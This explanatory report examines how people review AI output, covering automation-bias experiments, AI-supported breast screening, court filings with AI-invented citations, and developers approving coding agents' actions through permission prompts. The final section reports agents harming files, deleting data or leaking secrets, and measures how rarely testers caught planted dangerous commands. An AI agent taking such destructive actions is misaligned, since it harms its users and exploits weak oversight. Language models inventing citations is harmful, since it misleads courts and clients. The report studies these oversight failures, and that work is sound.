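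Explanations are most likely to help when they point to something the reviewer can check faster than she could redo the whole case. If a loan officer read "Takings fell by half in the spring", she could check the bakery's accounts and might then find the insurer's letter about the burst pipe. "Low score for income stability" would give her nothing specific to check. But this is more an argument about design than a tested result, and the missing rice suggests that people may ignore even an easy check. The Greek teachers had a list of which answers were right, which is better than an explanation, and many still left part of the error in place.

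### Judging first: early promise and a poor result

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people think. People had to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

With these designs, people picked the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 8 per cent. The 27 per cent combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly from each other, so it does not measure the effect of judging first alone. It is still far below the 49 per cent that people achieved without any AI. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the three designs made no difference (57 per cent against 56), so people must have done worse on the good suggestions, by enough to roughly cancel the gain.

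Participants also tended to do worst on the AI's wrong suggestions when using the designs they liked and trusted most. An organisation that picks a design by asking its reviewers which they prefer may therefore end up with the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

In the heart-sound experiment, judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, the group that judged first classified 52 per cent of the recordings correctly, against 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. All the recommendations were wrong, and the judge-first group's final accuracy was below that of its unaided judgements, so some participants had changed correct answers to wrong ones.

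The groups differed by little more than one recording in ten. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied a lot. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true difference anywhere from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The paper reports that the two groups changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037). But a repeat of the experiment could easily find no harm, so it is safer to conclude that judging first did not help than that it made things worse.

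Even so, there is a good reason why it might backfire. Judging first brings disagreements into the open, and the reviewer then has to decide whom to believe. Suppose a physician is right about 80 per cent of recordings, believes that the AI is right about 96 per cent, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 recordings she would expect these disagreements:

- The AI is right and she is wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 × 100 = 19.2
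- She is right and the AI is wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 × 100 = 3.2

So when they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right 19.2 times out of 22.4, or 86 per cent of the time. It is then sensible to defer to the AI, and the participants who did so may have been acting reasonably on a false figure the researchers had given them. They could have learned that the 96 per cent figure was no longer accurate only from the growing number of disagreements.

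The two experiments also differed in how people could check the AI when they disagreed with it. The meal AI provided a list that they could compare with the photograph, while the heart-sound AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so physicians could only replay the recording. The meal AI was also wrong in a quarter of cases throughout, whereas the heart-sound AI contradicted every correct judgement in the last block. Repeated contradiction may reduce a person's confidence, which would fit the falling confidence in the unaided judgements. No one has tested any of these explanations directly. A study could vary only the accuracy figure that reviewers receive.

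If the problem lies in how people settle disagreements, an organisation can still have reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, but change what happens when the two differ. It could send each disagreement to a second reviewer who has seen neither answer, which takes extra time only in the disputed cases. It should also give reviewers an up-to-date figure for the AI's accuracy on the organisation's own cases, not the supplier's figure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular independent judgements could also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, although these judgements take longer.

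### From the laboratory to the job

Wrong suggestions were far more common in these experiments than they are in most workplaces:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Working teachers | The only one each teacher saw |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | 4 of the 7 scored |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and final-year students | 20 of 40 |
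| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | About 1 in 4 |

People find rare errors harder to spot, so catch rates at work could well be lower than in the experiments. Workplaces also add fatigue, quotas and other duties. But a teacher at school knows the pupil and may have to defend the mark to a parent, whereas the teachers in the experiment typically spent seven minutes on a survey in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. A physician in a clinic can examine the patient as well as listen to a recording. Some of these differences could lower catch rates and others could raise them, and nobody knows which matter more. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its own physicians catch 58 per cent of errors or more.

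Professionals can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The physicians who rejected good advice in the first heart-sound block and followed bad advice in the last did so within a single session. Telling reviewers to trust the AI less would lead them to follow bad advice less often but reject good advice more often. The Greek study's researchers are developing a course to teach teachers when their judgement is likely to be wrong. That is a better aim, but earlier research found that training did not prevent automation bias, so the course needs a test of whether teachers correct more wrong marks afterwards.

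The effect of effort seems the most likely of these results to carry over to real jobs, because it has already appeared outside this kind of experiment. Survey researchers have long known that people learn to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions.

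## Breast screening, where AI has both misled and helped readers

In small breast-screening experiments where AI gave many wrong answers, those answers misled even very experienced radiologists. But in a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those without it, and did a little over half as much reading.

### How radiologists read mammograms

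Screening programmes invite women who mostly feel well, so nearly all the mammograms (breast X-rays) are normal. A reader in Germany's programme interprets hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. People tend to miss rare targets under these conditions.

European guidelines therefore recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Difficult cases go to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for roughly every 2,300 second readings,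 and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Even two readers miss some cancers. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. When radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 per cent of these cases, so there is room for AI to help.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

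| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Experience helped most when the suggested category was too high, because inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow those suggestions.

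The table compares different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. Not every wrong category would have harmed a patient, since the two most suspicious categories both normally lead to a biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening. That seems right, because a clinic would soon stop using a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

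A smaller follow-up tested whether explanations help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six radiologists read 200 examinations three times: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas behind its recommendation. The researchers had secretly moved 30 per cent of the recommendations by one category. The least experienced readers made biased decisions in 41.7 per cent of the altered cases without heatmaps and 20 per cent with them. Most earlier studies found less benefit from explanations. But this study had only two radiologists at each level of experience, and they always saw the heatmaps last, after reading every examination twice.

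### Missed cancers and false alarms

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study mostly made errors of commission, meaning that they followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) reports an experiment that also tested errors of omission, using a commercial product's real mistakes. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it at least six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 28 that the AI had misread: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had marked as suspicious.

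For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI.

The false alarms did no such damage. Working alone, the typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 normal mammograms. With the AI, that rose to five or six, even though the AI had marked something on every one. These must have been difficult images, since the readers wanted to recall most of the women even without the AI. Each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and the AI marked anything that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out something on it when working alone, but only two did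 with the AI. Low scores may have reassured them, although such marks counted as false alarms in the study.

Readers can correct an AI's false alarm more easily than a missed cancer. They can examine a harmless spot that the AI marks and dismiss it, but they can find a cancer it leaves unmarked only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would have without the AI. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib's team attributes the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

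The eye-tracking data support this only weakly. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This fall of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. Similarly, people in earlier automation studies sometimes looked at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

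Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which could explain part of the result. With the AI, they recalled fewer of the women in both groups, those with missed cancers and those with false alarms, and a general reluctance would have lowered both numbers too. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the experiment can't completely separate this reluctance from the AI's influence.

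Another experiment found a similar gap between correcting missed cancers and correcting false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers after either an AI or a colleague. The radiologists found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38 per cent) and rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49 per cent). These figures count each breast separately for each second reader.

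These radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. The Greek teachers deferred more to the AI when the marks were harsh, so people do not consistently defer more to a machine or to a colleague. But the radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers the AI had marked correctly. Final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI read first, because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

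### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain how it worked. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which decided how many radiologists would read it:

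- Score 1 to 7: one radiologist, with no AI marks on the image.
- Score 8 or 9: one radiologist, who could also see marks on suspicious areas.
- Score 10: two radiologists, who could also see the marks. The riskiest 1 per cent or so carried an extra flag, and readers had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists saw the score from the start, but saw the marks only after reading the images themselves. About 7 per cent of the examinations scored 10.

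The final results, covering what happened to the women over the following two years, appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
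|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than the reader experiments provide, because the women were real patients who were randomly assigned to each group.

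The researchers ruled out a rise of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers, as they had set out to do, but they did not establish a fall. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a sizeable fall or a modest rise. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the result, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

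Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared at the next screening, and finding them early could still help. Others might never have caused problems, and treating those women would harm them. The extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade form of non-invasive cancer, which is reassuring. But Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

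### Why the experiments and the trial can both be right

Like the earlier study of students in simulated aircraft, these experiments mainly measured what happens when the aid is wrong, whereas MASAI measured results across all examinations, including the large majority where the AI's output was useful.

Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI misses 13 of them. This roughly matches earlier studies of the MASAI system, in which 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. If readers' detection rate on those 13 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment, they miss about four more cancers, which they can offset by finding five more of the other 87. But the AI in that experiment missed 14 of the 40 cancers. At that rate it would miss 35 in 100, and readers would miss about 11 more of those and need to find 11 more of the remaining 65.

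The 32-point figure may not apply to MASAI, because the experiment used a different product. Readers may also be less prepared for an AI's errors when it makes fewer of them. But even if MASAI's radiologists had been as likely to be misled by the AI's misses as the British readers were, they could still have found more cancers overall.

The AI also did different jobs in the two studies. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, it suggested the category that the radiologist had to assign, so the radiologist could finish the task by agreeing. In MASAI, it pointed to the women and areas that deserved more attention, and the radiologist still had to decide about recall. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the product in the eye-tracking experiment also marked areas instead of giving a diagnosis, and it still misled readers.

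Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score, hoping for a "beneficial bias" that would make them quicker to clear low-risk women and slower to clear high-risk ones. If 87 per cent of the 338 cancers were among the 3,800 examinations that scored 10, roughly one woman in 13 in that group had cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 among those with lower scores. A radiologist opening a high-risk examination therefore had much more reason than usual to expect a cancer, which may offset the tendency to miss rare targets.

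Removing normal mammograms would not by itself have this effect, because cancer would still be rare among those left. Jeremy Wolfe, who ran the experiments on rare targets, noted in a comment reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that setting aside half of all examinations would raise the cancer rate among the rest only from about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

The radiologists' review clearly changed outcomes, so it was not nominal. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. If they had recalled everyone who scored 10, more than 7 per cent of the women screened would have come back for tests, instead of 2.1 per cent.

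### Sending a second reader only where the risk is high

MASAI offers an alternative to reviewing every case equally. A radiologist still read every examination, so almost all of the reduction in workload came from fewer second readings. A bank could similarly have one officer read every loan file and a second officer read the riskiest tenth. MASAI did not test leaving low-risk cases to the AI alone, so it does not support doing that.

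The weakness of this approach is that the score estimates the chance of cancer, not the chance that the AI is wrong. Most cancers the AI overlooks get low scores, so only one reader checks them, and that reader sees a reassuring score and usually no marks. The British readers did worst in a similar situation.

MASAI has not yet shown how often its radiologists caught those errors. Its overall results show that any cancers readers missed because of low scores were too few to outweigh the gains elsewhere, but they don't give a catch rate. The high override rate for flagged women doesn't give one either, because it doesn't show how many of the roughly 400 women whom radiologists cleared had cancer after all. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says her team is now running the same AI on the control group's images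 to compare how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk examinations with and without it. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible on the original mammograms.

The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the reading order as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, added AI to the reading process in different ways and raised detection by only 4 to 5 per cent. Different software or a different workflow could explain the smaller gain. MASAI's 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, all worked at one unit with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

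Hospitals that copy the trial may not be using the same version of the AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. A future update might not improve results at all, and a radiologist could easily fail to notice. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

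A hospital could also send a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist who does not see the score. However, only about one in 1,100 of these examinations contains a cancer, so a sample of 10,000 would include only about nine, and following up interval cancers is probably more practical. Random sampling suits organisations where errors are more common. If a bank's AI wrongly clears 2 per cent of its low-risk files, a second officer who reads 500 of them at random should find about ten mistakes, and can then check how many the first officer caught.

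## Court filings and reports with invented sources

Checking whether a court case exists is much easier than spotting a cancer on a scan, because a lawyer can look up the citation in a database. Language models sometimes invent cases, quotations and studies, known as hallucinations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how the problem became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Since then, lawyers, judges and consultants have kept signing documents that contain invented material, although they had the skill to check them and the authority to change them.

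### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion asked the court to grant part of the request without first notifying the other side. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer at the firm, told the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. His letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), lists corrections to 21 paragraphs.

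Many of the corrections keep the cited case but change a page number, a year or the quoted words. For example, the motion attributed to one decision the statement that the defendants "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the firm replaced the quoted words with different ones. Dietderich thought that people were at least partly responsible for some of the errors but did not say which errors, so the 21 paragraphs are not a count of AI inventions.

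The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and tracked whether they had. The training included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required lawyers to check every citation they got from an AI program. Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed these rules for the motion. The firm's general process for reviewing citations also missed the false ones. Dietderich did not explain whether the reviewers looked up every case, checked a few, or assumed that whoever wrote the draft had already done it.

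Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge and to Boies Schiller, and said it would file a corrected motion that day. It also rechecked its other filings in the case and found smaller mistakes, which it did not attribute to AI. The firm began considering changes to its training and review, though more training may not help much, since its lawyers had already received clear warnings.

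### False cases in judges' orders

US trial judges sometimes sign orders drafted by one side's lawyer, even though a judge should be a stronger safeguard than a colleague, having no stake in either side's argument. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside what seems to have been such an order (Watkins, 2025). A woman had asked to reopen her divorce, saying her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he gave notice of the case by publication. The trial court refused, citing two cases that do not exist. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both earlier and appears to have prepared the order.

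On appeal, the wife pointed out the two fake cases. Lynch did not respond, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeal judges ordered a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. They suspected she had used AI but made no finding about it.

Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor in a Georgia murder case, admitted using AI. She used it to draft her briefs and the order denying Hannah Payne a new trial, and did not check the citations (Land, 2026, *Payne v. State*). The trial judge signed the order, although at least nine of its citations were invented or did not support the point they were cited for. Law & Crime reported that Leslie's draft ran to 37 pages and the signed order to 33, so somebody may have edited the text without looking up the cases.

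The Georgia Supreme Court set the order aside and told the trial court not to let either side draft the new one. It suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices objected to admonishing the district attorney, whose name was on the briefs, because she "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". Their objection is reasonable, since the head of a large office cannot look up every citation, but if she relies on her staff to do it, her name on a brief adds no further check.

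Errors can also start in the judge's office. In October 2026 a federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case over an order that cited a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The trial court said that a law clerk had used AI, and called the errors "clerical".

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

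In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on a computer system that automates welfare penalties. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

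In an email on 1 July, days before the final version, a department official told Deloitte that links in footnotes 1 and 9 did not work. DEWR listed these under "formatting issues". Links to real pages often break, and those footnotes may have been genuine, but a link that does not open is a good reason to ask whether the source exists.

The department learned of the invented sources in August from a journalist's questions. According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte first assured officials that the problems were limited to the footnotes and references, and did not disclose that it had used AI. On 3 October the department published a corrected version, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised and said that its staff had not followed its review and oversight processes. Sullivan & Cromwell said much the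 same six months later.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the price, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. In February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### What the database of invented citations counts

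Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). He leaves out most cases in which one side only accuses the other of doing so. The database therefore misses every fake citation that nobody noticed, and probably some that a lawyer corrected before a judge commented on them.

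Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, and these cases show skilled people failing to check.

Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented hallucination for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. But many of those cases presumably contained no AI-written filing, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often lawyers who use AI fail to check its citations.

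### Why several reviews can fail together

Organisations often add reviewers in the hope that each will catch what the others missed. Suppose 1,000 false citations go past three reviewers, and each reviewer misses 20 per cent of the errors she actually checks. The number that get through depends heavily on how the reviewers work:

| How the three reviewers work | False citations that get through |
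|---|---|
| All three check everything independently | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 (0.8%) |
| The first checks, and the other two rely on her | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 (20%) |
| The first checks everything, and the other two each check a random quarter | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 128 (12.8%) |

In the last row, each later reviewer lets through 80 per cent of the false citations that reach her: the 75 per cent she does not check and a fifth of the 25 per cent she does. The documents carry three signatures in every row. Three reviewers can do worse than one. If the first reviewer is less careful because two colleagues will check the document after her, and she misses 40 per cent, then 400 false citations get through when the others rely on her.

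Reviewers who all check properly can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose half of the false citations are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reviewer misses 40 per cent of the other half. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent overall, but 32 false citations get past all three reviewers (500 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), four times as many as in the first row.

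A later reviewer might understandably rely on an earlier one. A partner who receives a draft from a capable colleague expects the colleague to have checked it, and the colleague may expect the firm's citation review to catch any remaining errors. Sullivan & Cromwell's manual told lawyers to check what they received from an AI program, but a later reviewer might not know that AI had written part of the draft.

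Reviewers also get less warning from the text than they used to. Bad citations tended to come from rushed or sloppy drafts, and the sloppy writing would prompt a senior lawyer to look more closely. AI writes fluently whether or not it is accurate, and people tend to believe text that is easy to read, as Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*. The citation in Lynch's request for legal fees, "Johnson v. Johnson, 285 Ga. 408 (2009)", looks just like a citation to a real case.

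A signature covers the whole document, but often nobody is assigned to look up the cases it cites. Everyone who signs can still honestly believe that the document was reviewed.

Invented citations also get past review in scientific publishing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 of them. Preprint moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of these errors.

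People outside the team that produced the document found the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell, in the Georgia divorce and at Deloitte. They had a reason to look, and nothing led them to assume that somebody else already had. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that lawyers are professionally obliged to check the other side's citations. Those checks are a useful extra safeguard, but a firm should not count on them, especially when it asks a judge to act before the other side has had notice.

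### Sanctions and automatic checks

Perhaps these are ordinary professional failings. Lawyers have always had to check the work of junior colleagues, and Clio argues that the same duty covers AI, so following the existing rules matters more than adding new ones. If so, sanctions should gradually teach lawyers to check.

Sanctions have not solved the problem so far. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that publicity about the first case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called this naive. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, the database recorded 526 US cases in 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026, although recorded fines had passed $1.15 million.

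Some lawyers cited invented sources again after a warning. Scientific American describes one in Alabama who promised a court that it would not happen again, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer had to explain to the court why it should not impose sanctions, and included more false citations in the explanation, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

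Sanctions may still have had an effect. Far more people were using AI by 2026, and judges had learned to look for invented cases, so the count might have risen faster without the fines. Charlotin's count did eventually fall, from 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, though that number will rise.

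Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. In a test of free ChatGPT models, GPT-5.1, now an old model, invented 6.57 per cent of its legal citations, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. The newest models almost never invent academic references, according to an analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. If Charlotin is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before and have fewer fakes to catch. A fall in errors is therefore poor evidence that review has improved.

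Automatic checks look more promising than fines. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up one citation at a time, and another for software developers that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. A senior partner's earlier approval of the brief would not cause such a tool to skip a citation.

However, a lookup only shows that a case exists. Legal Reader cites a breakdown of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were real cases that the filing misrepresented, and 20 per cent were false quotations. A perfect lookup would catch the invented cases. Software could also search each opinion for the quoted words, which might catch most of the false quotations. Somebody has to read the case to find out whether the filing misrepresents it.

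That share may grow as models stop inventing cases. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A reviewer who sees that every citation passed the lookup may also assume that the cases support the argument.

A firm could reduce this risk by having a named person look up each citation and record the passage that supports the point. A second reviewer could then look up a few at random without seeing those notes. At five minutes per citation, the first person would need 3 hours and 20 minutes for a motion with 40 citations, and the firm has to allow that time even for an emergency motion.

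## Developers who approve the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that carries out a programming task in many steps. It writes code, runs commands on the developer's computer, changes files and fetches material from the internet. A developer who works with one can face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions in a day, whereas a lawyer may check the citations in a brief once, before filing it. The developer has to review the agent's actions as well as its code, because an agent might write a working program but delete a database or copy a password to a public website along the way, and nothing in the finished code would show it.

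### What a permission prompt asks

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act. *Permission modes*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that its agent Claude Code, when in manual mode, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer then approves or rejects the action. Baum and Laux would call the developer a gate, because the action does not happen without the developer's approval.

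A developer who approves a coding agent's actions has the authority to refuse them and usually the skill to judge them, but she often lacks information. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case where users learn least about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, so a developer would have to open the script to know what she was allowing.

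The same paper examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few cases involved both.

Checking properly also takes time. Suppose a developer is asked to approve 200 commands a day, each takes 30 seconds to check, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She would spend 100 minutes a day on checking, or more than eight hours for each dangerous command. Her own work is also delayed, because the agent cannot continue until she answers.

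### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company said such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

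The 97 per cent approval rate amounts to an override rate of 3 per cent, which does not show how many dangerous commands users caught. The rise from 93 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have made fewer bad proposals or users may have become less careful.

By mid-2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The 97 per cent figure covers only the prompts that users still saw.

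Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of these users, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who review code carefully may therefore still approve actions without close review.

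Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more, the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. The survey cannot show what caused the gap, and it relies on people's own accounts. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can also be sensible.

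### Anthropic's test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The test measures the catch rate for these planted errors.

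The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the decline in attention that Mackworth measured during long watches. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest, and part of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

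Developers may also be better at catching dangerous commands at work than this result suggests. A tester has little to lose if a command wipes a practice environment, whereas a developer could lose her own work or her employer's data. But developers may do worse at work because these testers knew they were being evaluated, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a working day can bring far more than 50 prompts. It is hard to tell which difference matters most.

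Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Their catch rate would be no better than chance if they rejected about 14 per cent of those too, but if they rejected almost none, the 143 rejections would show that at least some testers were reading the commands.

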